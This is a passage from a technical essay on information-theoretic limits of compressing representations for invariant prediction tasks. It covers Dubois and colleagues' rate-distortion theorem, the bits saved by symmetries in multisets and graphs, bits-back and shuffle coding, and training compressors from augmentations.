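where p(x′|y) is the distribution of the simulated input when the target is y. Another version takes the worst value of y instead of the average. *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) interprets deficiency as the cost of reconstructing one experiment from another, where an experiment is the set of distributions of an observation, one for each value of the unknown. It is also the largest excess risk over all decision problems about Y with losses between 0 and 1. *On Experiments* (2025) presents this equality as a quantitative version of Blackwell's theorem, which is the case of zero deficiency.

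The substitute input in the proof of the square-root bound is one such simulation, though not always the best. When the record shows "A, B or C", it outputs A or B two-thirds of the time, and its average total variation distance is 0.100. Outputting A or B three-quarters of the time reduces this distance to 0.0625. No simulation does better, because deciding whether to cancel the event has an excess risk of exactly 0.0625 when the loss from a rained-out event is 1/4. Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound further, to 0.149.

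A user may care about only a few decisions. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) audits an existing representation by comparing Bayes risks on declared decision problems. The audit requires no guarantee about other problems.

### All targets at once

Changing the target is more serious than changing the loss, because I(X;Y|Z) is specific to Y. Let X consist of two independent fair bits, B and C, and let Z be B. The excess risk is zero for predicting B, but anyone predicting C from Z can only guess. A representation can also store too much. Soltanalian (2026), in *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, describes a case in which B is the only thing anyone will ever predict, so a representation that also stores C holds exactly one bit that serves no task.

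A guarantee for a target Y carries over to a new target Y′ when one can compute Y′ from Y, possibly with independent noise. By the data-processing inequality, I(X;Y′|Z) is then at most I(X;Y|Z). For example, a representation that loses little information about an animal's species loses no more about its biological family.

van Rooyen and Williamson (2014), in *Le Cam meets LeCun*, used deficiency to study features, their word for a representation, that have to serve every target. They fixed the distribution of X and let the target, the available actions and the bounded loss vary. The hardest task is to reconstruct X itself. For losses between 0 and 1, the largest excess risk over all tasks equals the lowest probability of reconstructing X incorrectly.

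This follows from another substitution, in which someone who has Z reconstructs the input as accurately as possible and then acts as if the reconstruction were the real input. When the reconstruction is correct, the decision is the same as with X, and otherwise the additional loss is at most 1, so the expected additional loss is at most the probability of a reconstruction error. No smaller bound holds for every task, because reconstruction is itself one of the tasks. By the Hellman–Raviv inequality, which van Rooyen and Williamson also use, the probability of a reconstruction error is at most half of H(X|Z) in bits.

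A representation that must predict every target well can be compressed only slightly. In the example of ten fair coin flips, the number of heads has a rate of 2.706 bits, but the best guess of the whole record from it is right with probability 11/1,024. The largest excess risk over all tasks is therefore 0.989. Reducing that risk to 0.01 requires a rate of at least 9.82 of the original 10 bits, by Fano's inequality, which limits H(X|Z) when reconstruction errors are rare.

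The loss is worse for continuous inputs. Soltanalian proves that if X is a continuous quantity known exactly, every finite-rate representation has an excess risk arbitrarily close to 1 on some task with finitely many actions. The number of actions in these tasks grows without limit. If the number of actions is fixed, a finite rate can be enough for some families of tasks.

van Rooyen and Williamson acknowledge that users seldom need features for every possible task, and they left the theory of restricted families open. The number of heads shows how much a restriction can help, since it has zero excess risk on every task that ignores the order of the flips. In such a family, the hardest task is only to identify the equivalence class of the input.

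## How many bits does a whole family of invariant tasks need?

The hardest task in an invariant family determines how many bits the whole family needs. Suppose that no invariant task may lose more than δ bits of log loss when people predict from the representation instead of the input. Dubois and colleagues proved that the minimum rate is then

Rate(δ) = max(0, H(M(X)) − δ),

where M(X) labels the equivalence class of the input. Lossless prediction costs exactly the entropy of the class label, and each bit of tolerance saves one bit of storage. To prove this, one shows that the hardest task is to predict M(X) itself, and then looks for the cheapest encoder that keeps the loss on that task within δ.

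### The hardest invariant task

The distortion of a representation Z is its largest excess risk over all invariant tasks:

D(X,Z) = sup (R[Y|Z] − R[Y|X]), over all invariant tasks Y.

Here sup means the least upper bound, which is the maximum if some task reaches it. The family is infinite, since it includes every way of labelling the classes and every way of adding noise to the labels, but finding the least upper bound doesn't require searching through it.

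Since M(X) determines the probabilities of every invariant task, Y is independent of X given M(X). The encoder has no other access to Y, so Z adds nothing to M(X) either, and

H(Y|X) = H(Y|M(X),Z).

Under log loss, both Bayes risks are conditional entropies. The excess risk is therefore

H(Y|Z) − H(Y|M(X),Z) = I(Y;M(X)|Z),

which is how much the class would tell someone about the target if they already had Z. Mutual information is symmetric, so this is also how much the target would tell them about the class:

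I(Y;M(X)|Z) = H(M(X)|Z) − H(M(X)|Y,Z).

The first term on the right is the same for every task. The second is the entropy of a discrete label, so it is never negative. The excess risk of any invariant task is therefore at most H(M(X)|Z).

The task of predicting M(X) reaches this limit. It belongs to the family because equivalent inputs have the same class label with certainty. When Y is the class label, someone who knows Y has no uncertainty left about the class, and the second term is zero. Hence

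D(X,Z) = H(M(X)|Z).

For the record of ten fair coin flips, where tasks ignore the order, storing only the first flip gave an excess risk of 2.63 bits when predicting the number of heads. The number of heads is a maximal invariant, so no task that ignores the order has a higher excess risk with this representation.

### The minimum rate

Rate-distortion theory requires a fixed distortion for each pair of x and z. Dubois and colleagues use −log₂ p(M(x)|z), whose average is H(M(X)|Z). These probabilities depend on the encoder, but we can remove that dependence as in the information bottleneck, by having each codeword represent a forecast q of the class and using −log₂ q(M(x)) as the distortion. The problem is then to compress a single discrete label under log loss.

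For any encoder that respects the tolerance,

I(X;Z) ≥ I(M(X);Z) = H(M(X)) − H(M(X)|Z) ≥ H(M(X)) − δ.

The first inequality is the data-processing inequality, and the last follows from the tolerance. The first becomes an equality when Z reveals nothing about which member of the class the input was. A good encoder therefore discards all differences within a class before anything else.

To reach the lower bound, take M(X) and erase it at random, as one can with a deterministic label. The encoder outputs the class label with probability 1 − α and a blank otherwise, which gives

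H(M(X)|Z) = αH(M(X)) and I(X;Z) = (1 − α)H(M(X)).

With α = δ/H(M(X)), the distortion is δ and the rate is H(M(X)) − δ, as required. If δ is at least H(M(X)), a representation that stores nothing is good enough.

The linear rate-distortion function for log loss was known before Dubois and colleagues' theorem. *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime* (2012) notes that its formula has the same form whether or not the source's symbols are equally likely. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) points out that, because the function is linear, one can reach the optimum by storing some symbols perfectly and skipping the rest. Dubois and colleagues then reduced an infinite family of tasks to one label.

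For a single noisy task, the tradeoff between rate and log loss is usually a curve instead of a line. In the weather example, accepting 0.064 bits of additional log loss reduced the rate from 1.5 bits to 0.81, a reduction more than ten times the increase in loss. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) uses the older term "indirect" for such problems, because the encoder sees X but the user judges the representation by how well it predicts Y. Predicting M(X) isn't indirect in this sense, since the encoder can compute M(X) exactly. Every bit that it omits about the class adds a full bit to the loss on the hardest task.

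Some familiar results are special cases. If no two different inputs are equivalent, M(X) is X itself, and the lossless rate is Shannon's H(X). If inputs are equivalent exactly when one known function t assigns them the same label, the lossless rate is H(t(X)), the rate for a single deterministic task. If all inputs are equivalent, the rate is zero, because no invariant task then depends on the input.

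For the ten coin flips, the lossless rate is 2.706 bits, and a tolerance of half a bit reduces it to 2.206. The optimal encoder erases 18.5% of the counts. Storing its output literally would take at least 2.90 bits on average, more than storing the exact count, because the code must also record where the random blanks fell. Mutual information does not count this randomness, which is independent of the input. In practice, one can fix in advance which records to skip. Out of every 1,000 records, the archive would store 815 counts and skip 185, using about 2,200 bits if it codes the counts jointly.

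### What the theorem assumes

Dubois and colleagues assume that there are countably many equivalence classes and that H(M(X)) is finite. Rotations of the plane violate the first condition if vector length is continuous, because an exact length contains infinitely many bits. Differential entropy, the usual substitute for entropy with continuous quantities, does not help because it changes if we label the classes by squared length instead of length.

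They reply that computers store rounded numbers, so real tasks are always invariant to some rounding as well. This makes the classes countable, but the number of bits needed depends on the rounding. If the length is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, storing it takes 10 bits when tasks ignore everything after the tenth binary digit, and 20 bits when they ignore everything after the twentieth. The theorem gives a useful figure for a continuous invariant only if the designer knows how much precision the tasks need.

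Countably many classes can still have infinite entropy, for example if the probability of class n is proportional to 1/(n log² n) for n from 2 upwards. Under log loss, no finite rate then meets any finite tolerance, because H(M(X)|Z) stays infinite. For losses between 0 and 1, Soltanalian proves that if the full evidence determines a quantity with countably many possible values, finite summaries can bring the worst excess risk over all tasks with finitely many actions arbitrarily close to zero. A summary can keep the labels of the common classes and merge all the rare ones, which causes errors only when a rare class occurs. This fails for a continuous quantity, which has no common values to keep.

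As in ordinary rate-distortion theory, the rate is a limit for coding many independent inputs jointly.

The assumption that matters most in practice is probably that the family contains every invariant target, including M(X). A narrower set of invariant tasks never needs more than H(M(X)) bits and may need fewer. For example, if users only ask whether the number of heads is odd, one bit is enough, instead of 2.706.

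### Other losses at zero tolerance

Dubois and colleagues prove that the lossless rate for a whole invariant family is H(M(X)) for essentially every loss in common use. Storing only the best decision can sometimes save bits when there is a single task, but not when the representation must serve the whole family.

They call a loss information-preserving if, for every target that is a fixed function of the input, Z determines the target whenever it predicts the target as well as X does. Losses that are zero only for the exact answer, such as squared error, absolute error and the error rate, have this property. So do strictly proper scoring rules, under which only the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. A loss that is the same for every prediction does not have it, and its lossless rate is zero.

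On every invariant task, a predictor can do as well from M(X) as from X under any loss, so H(M(X)) bits are enough. M(X) is also one of the tasks, and the input determines it, so a lossless Z must determine it too. This takes at least H(M(X)) bits.

Yes/no tasks are enough to make this rate necessary, so the lower bound does not require a task whose label has millions of values. For example, the tasks could be "is the input in class 1?", "is it in class 2?" and so on. A representation that answers all of them without error determines the class.

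### When a maximal invariant is a minimal sufficient statistic

M(X) is sufficient for every task in the family. It is also minimal for the family as a whole, because any representation with zero excess risk on every task determines M(X). A single task may need less information than M(X) contains.

The label probabilities are the minimal sufficient representation for a single task, so M(X) is minimal for that task exactly when no two classes have the same label probabilities. If the task is to predict whether the number of heads is odd, there are only two possible sets of label probabilities, so the minimal representation takes 1 bit. If the target is instead one of the ten flips, picked at random afterwards, the probability of heads is the number of heads divided by ten. Each of the eleven possible counts gives a different probability, so the number of heads is minimal for this task.

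The whole record contains only 0.08 bits of information about the random flip, but predicting the flip losslessly takes 2.706 bits, as much as the whole family. If we tolerate a loss of 0.08 bits, this task alone needs no bits, while the family still needs about 2.63.

Similar conditions determine when M(X) is minimal in the classical sense, as a sufficient statistic for an unknown parameter θ of the distribution of X. *Geometric Factorization of Sufficient Harmonic Representations* (Stewart, 2026) considers classes defined by a symmetry group, where each class contains all the inputs that the symmetries can produce from a given input. The class label is sufficient for θ if inputs in the same class have equal probability for every θ. It is also minimal if the ratio of the probabilities of any two inputs in different classes changes with θ.

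A record of ten coin flips with k heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where θ is the coin's bias. The ratio of the probabilities of two records with different counts is a power of θ/(1 − θ), which changes with θ, so the count is minimal sufficient for the bias. If the only symmetry is reading the record backwards, the class label is still sufficient, because reversing a record does not change its probability. But the label is no longer minimal, because many classes have the same number of heads, and their records are equally probable for every θ.

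Dubois and colleagues state the general rule that the two ideas coincide when the distribution of X is invariant and the equivalence relation is the coarsest one under which it is invariant. They add that real distributions are rarely invariant. For example, if a photograph counts as equivalent to its upside-down copy, the class label isn't sufficient for the proportion of upside-down photographs. It is still sufficient for every invariant target, which is all the theorem requires.

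### What a positive tolerance guarantees

At zero tolerance, the theorem settles what to keep. With a positive tolerance, it fixes the number of bits but leaves the choice of bits open. Any encoder that uses only M(X) satisfies

I(X;Z) = H(M(X)) − H(M(X)|Z),

so it lies exactly on the optimal line, whatever it discards. Two such encoders with the same rate also have the same distortion, but they may be useful for very different tasks.

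For example, an encoder for the ten flips could store only how far the number of heads is from five. It merges 4 with 6, 3 with 7 and so on, and has a rate of 1.952 bits and a distortion of 0.754. An encoder that stores the number of heads but erases it 27.9% of the time has the same rate and distortion. The table gives the excess risk of each encoder on four tasks, in bits.

| Target | Distance from five | Count erased 27.9% of the time |
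|---|---|---|
| The number of heads | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Whether there are more than five heads | 0.754 | 0.266 |
| Whether the number is odd | 0 | 0.279 |
| One of the ten flips, picked at random afterwards | 0.077 | 0.021 |

With the encoder that keeps the distance from five, one question can be answered perfectly, but another loses as much as the tolerance allows. Erasure spreads the loss across the targets in proportion to how much information the input contains about each. Log-loss distortion depends only on the first row, so it does not favour either encoder.

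The difference can be much larger for error rates. Let M(X) consist of 1,000 independent fair bits. One encoder always drops the first bit. Another keeps all 1,000 bits but replaces them all with a blank one time in a thousand. Both have a rate of 999 bits and a distortion of 1 bit.

With the first encoder, a predictor can only guess the missing bit, so the error rate on that task rises from 0 to 1/2. With the second, predictions get worse only when the record is blank. Guessing is then wrong at most half the time, so the error rate on any yes/no task rises by at most 1/2000. The worst excess error therefore differs by a factor of 1,000 between two encoders that are equally good by the theorem's measure.

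Dropping a randomly chosen bit each time still leaves a worst excess error of 1/2. Any given bit is missing only one time in a thousand, so tasks that predict a single bit are barely affected. But predicting whether the total number of ones is odd requires every bit, and since one is always missing, the prediction is no better than chance.

The tolerance alone is enough to bound the excess risk, by the reconstruction argument used for arbitrary tasks, with the class in place of the input. For any loss between 0 and 1, the excess risk is at most the probability of guessing the class wrongly, which is at most H(M(X)|Z)/2 for the best guess. A tolerance of δ bits therefore guarantees an excess risk of at most δ/2 on every invariant task.

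This bound is much better than the square-root bound for one target, because the tolerance now also limits the loss on M(X). It guarantees an excess error of at most one percentage point at a tolerance of 0.02 bits, whereas the square-root bound requires a tolerance of 0.0002 nats, or about 0.0003 bits. The new bound cannot be improved in general, since dropping one fair bit gives δ = 1 and an excess error of 1/2.

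Still, a tolerance of 0.02 bits saves almost none of the 1,000 bits. A designer who cares about error rates can save far more by choosing the encoder directly. Erasing 1% of the records saves 10 bits per record on average and raises the error rate on any yes/no task by at most half a percentage point, although its log-loss distortion is 10 bits. If the important tasks are known and few, the designer can also limit the risk of each one separately, as *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (Furutanpey and Bunte, 2026) does for finite lists of tasks.

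Erasure loses some records completely. That may be acceptable in a large archive, where people can see which records are blank and might fetch the originals, but it would be a bad way to store the only copy of a medical scan.

### Squared error

In an appendix, Dubois and colleagues extend the theorem to squared error, the usual loss for numerical targets. Multiplying a target by ten multiplies its squared error by a hundred, so the worst case would be infinite without a limit on the size of the targets. They require the average of Y² to be at most B², or the average squared length if Y is a vector. The distortion is then the largest mean squared error in predicting f(M(X)) from Z, over all functions f that satisfy this limit.

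They conclude that the distortion is always either 0 or B², which is true if Z is a deterministic function of M(X). Suppose such a Z merges two classes that both occur. Choose a target that is positive on one, negative on the other and zero everywhere else, with an average of zero within the merged group. Z then doesn't help predict the target, which can be scaled up until its mean square is B². Dropping one bit out of 1,000 therefore has the same worst-case squared error as storing nothing.

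The conclusion fails for random encoders. Let M(X) be a fair bit, coded as +1 or −1, and let Z be a copy that the encoder flips with probability p. The best prediction of M(X) from Z is (1 − 2p)Z. The hardest target is B·M(X), and its mean squared error is

B² − (1 − 2p)²B² = 4p(1 − p)B².

With p = 0.1 this is 0.36B², which is neither 0 nor B². The appendix wrongly restricts the search to targets that are uncorrelated with every function of Z. Subtracting the best prediction from a target leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with every function of Z, but with a random encoder this remainder depends on the encoder's noise as well as on the class, so it isn't an invariant target.

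The correct formula uses principal inertia components, which Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, define for any two discrete variables. They are the squares of the singular values of the operation that turns a function of one variable into its best prediction from the other, leaving out the trivial value for constants. If M(X) has m possible values, there are m − 1 components λᵢ, each between 0 and 1, counting zeros. Each comes with a function of M(X) that has mean zero and variance one, and these functions are uncorrelated with each other. Wang, Vo and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees*, write the error for any zero-mean target f as

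Σ cᵢ²(1 − λᵢ),

where cᵢ is the correlation of f with the i-th function, multiplied by the standard deviation of f. The worst target puts all of its variance on the function with the smallest component, so the distortion is B²(1 − λ_min). For the flipped bit, the only component is (1 − 2p)².

If Z has fewer possible values than M(X), at least one component is zero and the distortion is B², even for a random encoder. Both papers apply these components to privacy, where a zero can be desirable because some function of the data stays completely hidden. Here, a zero means that the representation is no help for at least one invariant task.

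Erasing M(X) with probability α makes every component equal to 1 − α, so the distortion is αB². The 999-bit encoder that drops a bit has a squared-error distortion of B², while the one that erases everything one time in a thousand has a distortion of B²/1000. Their worst-case squared errors therefore differ by a factor of 1,000, the same factor as for the yes/no tasks.

The correction also changes the minimum rate. Flipping a fair bit with probability 0.1 meets a tolerance of 0.36B² at a rate of 0.53 bits. If the distortion could only be 0 or B², the minimum rate would be 1 bit at every tolerance below B². Erasing the bit 36% of the time also meets the 0.36B² tolerance but requires 0.64 bits, so erasure, which is always optimal under log loss, is not always optimal here.

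Under log loss, M(X) is the hardest task for every encoder, so a single distortion function is enough. Under squared error, the hardest target depends on the encoder, and a code has to meet a distortion limit for every target at once. Soltanalian proves that the lowest achievable rate in this kind of worst case is again the minimum mutual information. This coding theorem covers suitably compact families of tasks with losses between 0 and 1 and a common finite number of actions.

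The squared-error version does not require countably many classes, but its minimum rate can still be infinite. Suppose M(X) is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target alternates between B and −B on finer and finer intervals. Any representation with a finite rate eventually fails to distinguish the intervals, and the error approaches B². The minimum rate is therefore infinite for every tolerance below B². Dubois and colleagues give a general lower bound on the rate, but it is only 1.27 bits for this example at a tolerance of 0.01. They suggest that the average excess risk over tasks may suit squared error better than the worst case, but the designer would then have to decide how much weight to give each task.

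## How many bits does a given symmetry save?

Lossless prediction for an invariant family takes H(M(X)) bits, whereas storing a discrete input exactly takes H(X) bits. Because the input determines its class, H(X) = H(M(X)) + H(X|M(X)), so the saving is

H(X) − H(M(X)) = H(X|M(X)).

The number of bits a symmetry saves is the uncertainty that remains about the input once its equivalence class is known. For ten fair coin flips whose order does not matter, the symmetry saves 7.294 of the 10 bits.

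### Finite groups

Many equivalences come from a group of transformations, a set of reversible changes to the input that includes the inverse of each change and the result of making any two in turn. Two inputs are equivalent if one of the transformations turns the first into the second. If a finite group G has |G| transformations, each class has at most |G| members. Identifying one of them takes at most log₂|G| bits on average, so

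H(X|M(X)) ≤ log₂|G|.

| Differences to ignore | Size of the group | Largest saving, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror flip | 2 | 1 |
| Rotations and reflections of a square | 8 | 3 |
| Cyclic shifts of a 32 by 32 image | 1,024 | 10 |
| Both of the previous two | 8,192 | 13 |
| Order of 1,000 distinct items | 1,000! | about 8,530 |

A cyclic shift moves the whole image across or down, and pixels that leave at one edge return at the opposite edge.

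The saving equals log₂|G| only if two conditions hold for almost every input. First, every transformation except the identity must change the input. An all-black image is its own mirror image, so its class has one member and ignoring flips saves nothing on it. In general, the class of x has |G|/s members, where s is the number of transformations that leave x unchanged. Second, all members of a class must be equally likely. If every photograph is 99 times as likely to be upright as upside down, ignoring the difference saves only 0.08 bits instead of 1, because a good compressor already uses very little space to record that a photograph is upright.

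### Sequences whose order is irrelevant

Storing a sequence of n items as a multiset, which keeps repeats but ignores order, saves at most log₂ n! bits, or roughly n(log₂ n − 1.44), because n items have n! permutations. Varshney and Goyal (2007), in *Benefiting from Disorder*, point out that this limit can exceed the entropy of the whole sequence. For ten fair coin flips, the limit is 21.8 bits, but the sequence has only 10 bits of entropy. The limit is too high here because many permutations only exchange heads with heads or tails with tails, which leaves the sequence unchanged.

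To get the exact saving, we count only the orders that differ. If value i occurs kᵢ times, there are n!/(k₁! k₂! …) of them. A source is exchangeable if all orders of the same items are equally likely, as with independent coin flips, and the saving is then

H(X|M(X)) = E[log₂ (n!/(K₁! K₂! …))],

where the capital letters are the random counts. Varshney and Goyal state that the order and the values of an exchangeable source are independent, so that one can code them separately without loss. This is true when no two items are equal. With ties, the values give some information about the order, since ten heads have one possible order while five heads and five tails have 252.

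For n independent flips with probability p of heads, the multiset is just the number of heads, and its entropy is approximately

½ log₂(2πe · p(1 − p) · n).

For a fair coin, the number of heads has an entropy of 2.7 bits for ten flips, 6.0 for a thousand and 11.0 for a million. Quadrupling the number of flips adds only about one bit, so ignoring the order saves almost all the bits in a long record.

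Varshney and Goyal prove that the number of bits needed to store a multiset of n values grows at most logarithmically with n when the number of possible values, m, is fixed. Each value's count is between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)ᵐ multisets, which take at most m log₂(n + 1) bits. The letter counts of a million-letter text in any language with a 26-letter alphabet therefore take at most about 518 bits.

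The saving is a smaller share of the total when there are so many possible items that ties are rare. A list of 1,000 random 64-bit identifiers takes 64,000 bits, and its order accounts for 8,530 of them, or 13%. Longer identifiers would make the list bigger without increasing the saving, which depends only on the number of items.

### Graphs whose node labels are irrelevant

A graph consists of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. A computer has to number the nodes to store it, but the numbers often mean nothing, as with the atoms of a molecule. Renumbering n nodes in all possible ways gives n! results, and some of these may be identical. An automorphism is a renumbering that leaves the list of edges unchanged. As Choi and Szpankowski (2011), in *Compression of Graphical Structures*, explain, a graph with |Aut| automorphisms has n!/|Aut| different numbered versions. If these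 are equally likely, ignoring the numbering saves

log₂ n! − E[log₂ |Aut|].

In Choi and Szpankowski's example, three numbered nodes can form eight graphs, which have 3 bits of entropy if they are equally likely. Without the numbering, the graphs differ only in how many edges they have. The four possible edge counts have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is 1.81 bits. The saving is 1.19 bits instead of log₂ 3! = 2.58, because every graph this small has automorphisms. In *Entropy Coding of Unordered Data Structures* (2024), Kunze, Severo and colleagues calculate the saving for real molecules. Exchanging the two hydrogen atoms of water changes nothing, so the saving is 2.58 − 1 = 1.58 bits. For the six atoms of ethylene, it is 9.49 − 3 = 6.49 bits.

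Choi and Szpankowski studied the Erdős–Rényi model, in which each pair of nodes has an edge with probability p, independently of the others. Unless p is very close to 0 or 1, almost every large graph in this model has no automorphism except the trivial one, so ignoring node numbers saves almost exactly log₂ n! bits. This saving is a larger share of the total for sparse graphs. With 1,000 nodes and p = 1/2, it is 8,530 of 499,500 bits, or 1.7%. With p = 0.01, the numbered graph has only about 40,400 bits, and the saving is 21%.

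The formula needs a correction when some numberings are impossible. In preferential-attachment models, nodes arrive one at a time and tend to link to nodes that already have many links. If the numbers record the order of arrival, many renumberings describe histories that could not have happened. *Compression and Symmetry* (2020) replaces n! with the number of feasible renumberings, which reduces the saving.

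### How coders collect the saving

Sorting a list before compressing it removes the order, but it saves no bits if the coder treats the items as independent. To save bits, the coder would have to update its probabilities after every item to account for the sorting, which is too slow when the number of possible items is huge. Severo, Townsend and colleagues (2021), in *Compressing Multisets with Large Alphabets using Bits-Back Coding*, avoid this by using already compressed data to choose the order.

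Their coder keeps its output as a stack of bits. Encoding an outcome of probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits to the stack, and decoding removes them again. Well-compressed bits look random, so one can also decode them with some other distribution, which gives a random draw from that distribution and uses up log₂(1/p) bits. To store a class with N equally likely members, the coder does the following:

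1. It decodes log₂ N bits from the stack to choose a member x of the class.
2. It encodes x in the ordinary way, which adds log₂(1/P(x)) bits.

In bits-back coding, the receiver decodes x, works out which choice the coder made, and encodes that choice to restore the bits the coder used to make it. The stack therefore grows by log₂(1/P(x)) − log₂ N bits, the ideal length for a class of probability N·P(x).

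For example, suppose the multiset is {a, b, b} and each letter has probability 1/2. The coder encodes each letter after drawing it. It first draws b, with probability 2/3, which removes 0.585 bits. It then draws a from the remaining {a, b}, which removes 1 bit. Only b is left, so drawing it removes no bits. Encoding the three letters adds 3 bits, so the net length is 1.415 bits, or log₂(8/3), which is the information content of a multiset with probability 3/8.

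The first draw needs some bits already on the stack, which add overhead. Severo and colleagues keep this overhead small, even for a single multiset, by drawing and encoding one item at a time. They tested the method on 10,000 distinct images of handwritten digits, whose order contains 118,458 bits, or just under 15 kB. Removing the order saved about 11.8 bits per image with each of two compression methods. This reduced the compressed size by 7.6% when a neural network compressed black-and-white versions of the images, but by only about 1.5% with the WebP image format, which used more bits per image.

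Ignoring order saves a larger share of the bits when the items are short. Databases that search for similar images or texts often group their entries into clusters and store a list of identifiers for each cluster. The order of each list is irrelevant. Identifiers for a million entries take 20 bits each, and in a cluster of 1,000 the order accounts for 8.5 of those bits per identifier. Severo, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Vector IDs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, reduced the space for identifiers by up to a factor of seven and the size of billion-entry indexes by 30%, without affecting search accuracy or speed. Many systems store identifiers in 32 or 64 bits, so some of this reduction may come from removing unused bits rather than from ignoring order.

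Kunze and colleagues' shuffle coding extends bits-back coding to graphs and other unordered data. The coder puts the graph into a standard numbering, uses bits from the stack to choose one of the n!/|Aut| different numberings, and encodes the result with any coder for numbered graphs. With a simple Erdős–Rényi model, shuffle coding reduced the rate from 2.11 to 1.14 bits per edge for small molecules and from 3.98 to 2.97 for social networks.

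This first version saved nothing on a single graph, because all the bits for choosing the numbering had to come from earlier data. It also had to find every automorphism exactly, which can be extremely slow. *Practical Shuffle Coding* (2024), by the same group, solves the first problem by encoding the graph in pieces. To save time, it distinguishes nodes only by their local surroundings, so it treats some nodes as interchangeable when they are not. This loses part of the saving, but it raised the rate by only 0.3% on social networks and 4% on small molecules. On a random graph with 300 million nodes and a billion edges, Kunze and colleagues saved 0.8 GB out of 3.4 GB. This was most of the possible saving, since the numbering of that many nodes contains at most 1.0 GB of information.

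Choi and Szpankowski's older coder, Szip, does not record the nodes' numbering. It picks a node, stores how many neighbours it has, and splits the other nodes into neighbours and non-neighbours. It then picks another node and stores the number of its neighbours in each group, and so on. Practical shuffle coding, at its best setting, used fewer bits than Szip on five of six real networks, mainly because it can use a better model of how such networks grow. In 2026, *Singular Relative Entropy Coding with Bits-Back Rejection Sampling* still described shuffle coding as the state of the art for unordered data.

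Data coded with a stack does not allow looking up a single item without decoding others first. In *Rooting Out Entropy*, Ismaili Alaoui, Nakajima and colleagues (2026) designed a compressed format for unnumbered graphs that lets a user follow edges directly, in logarithmic time. They store a spanning forest, a set of edges that connects the nodes without forming loops, separately from the remaining edges. Finding the forest that leaves the most compressible remainder is NP-hard, but a simple greedy method comes within 1.44 bits per node of the best choice.

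### Continuous symmetries

A vector in the plane has infinitely many rotated versions, so log₂|G| sets no finite limit on the saving. The saving depends on how precisely the direction would otherwise be stored. If all directions are equally likely, ignoring the direction saves 8.5 bits compared with storing it to the nearest degree, and 15.1 bits compared with storing it to the nearest hundredth of a degree. Each halving of the step size adds one bit to the saving.

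For smooth distributions, the share of bits saved approaches k/d as precision increases, where d is the number of continuous coordinates in the input and k is how many numbers it takes to locate an input within its class. This is because each extra binary digit of precision adds about d bits to the input and k bits to the saving. For rotations of the plane, the share is one half. For a vector with 1,000 coordinates, where any rotation is allowed, it is 99.9% because only the length matters. For rotations of a million-pixel photograph about its centre, it is only about one in a million because the rotation involves a single angle.

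*Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) obtains such a saving from the weights of language models pruned with SliceGPT, a method that removes rows and columns from the weight matrices. In these models, rotating the weights in one part of the network and undoing the rotation in the next part leaves the output unchanged. A rotation in D dimensions has D(D − 1)/2 free numbers. With D = 1,000 and 16 bits per number, that is about 1 MB per rotation. Using bits-back coding to choose the rotations reduced the total size of the models by 3–5%.

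Rounding makes continuous symmetries inexact. After He and colleagues rotated the weights and rounded them to 16 bits, the receiver could not always recover the originals exactly. They added a short correction code to restore the lost accuracy. Rounding also affects how one can define the classes. Vectors can be grouped by rounded length, but not by whether they are approximately rotations of each other, because that is not an equivalence relation.

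### Large savings on images

The symmetries people usually name for images have few parameters. Suppose a task ignores horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, scale, brightness and contrast, and each of these six has 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible values. A class of equivalent images then has at most 2⁹⁶ members, so ignoring all six saves at most 96 of the 8 million bits in a 1 MB photograph.

A symmetry saves much more if it acts on many parts of the image separately. A 32 by 32 colour image contains 3,072 colour values of 8 bits each. If tasks ignore the last bit of every value, the symmetry group has 2³⁰⁷² transformations and can save up to 3,072 bits, an eighth of the uncompressed image. Even so, discarding whole bits from every value cannot make the image a thousand times smaller and keep it recognisable.

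Reducing a 1 MB image to 1 kB saves about 7.99 million bits, so the average log₂ of the class size must be at least 7.99 million. Classes this large must contain images that differ in almost every detail. One way to define them is to treat images with the same caption as equivalent. The caption is then a maximal invariant, and the lossless rate is the entropy of the caption, however large the image. Dubois and colleagues obtained their largest measured savings using this idea.

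The coarser equivalence also leaves fewer invariant tasks. If the caption is "a dog on a beach", the guarantee covers predicting whether the picture shows a dog, but not which way the dog is facing.

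## How can a network be trained to keep only those bits?

The minimum rate H(M(X)) is easy to reach when someone can compute M(X). For coin flips, one counts the heads, compresses the count and discards the rest. But nobody has a formula that gives all equivalent photographs the same label. Designers usually have a set of augmentations instead. These are random changes to an input, such as a crop or a shift in brightness, that the designers believe leave the answers unchanged. Dubois and colleagues showed how to train a compressor from augmentations alone.

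### The original becomes the target

Let A(X) be a randomly augmented copy of X. The encoder sees only A(X), and someone then has to predict the original X from Z. Dubois and colleagues

minimise I(A(X);Z) + β R[X|Z]

in place of I(X;Z) + β R[M(X)|Z], where β is the weight on prediction loss. The substitution is exact under two conditions. A(X) must always be equivalent to X, and it must reveal nothing about X except its class, so that X and A(X) are independent given M(X).

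The first condition lets A(X) replace X as the source, since both have the same class and the minimum rate depends only on how the classes are distributed. The second lets X replace M(X) as the target. For a discrete X, which determines M(X),

H(X|Z) = H(M(X)|Z) + H(X|M(X),Z) = H(M(X)|Z) + H(X|M(X)).

The last step holds because Z comes from A(X), which contains no information about X beyond its class. H(X|M(X)) doesn't depend on the encoder, so lowering the loss on X lowers the loss on the class by the same amount.

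The lossless rate also takes a new form. The first condition alone gives

I(X;A(X)) = H(M(X)) + I(X;A(X)|M(X)),

and the second makes the last term zero. The minimum rate is then I(X;A(X)) − δ, or zero if δ is larger than I(X;A(X)). An augmentation that destroys more information about the input gives a lower rate, but it also leaves fewer tasks that the representation can serve.

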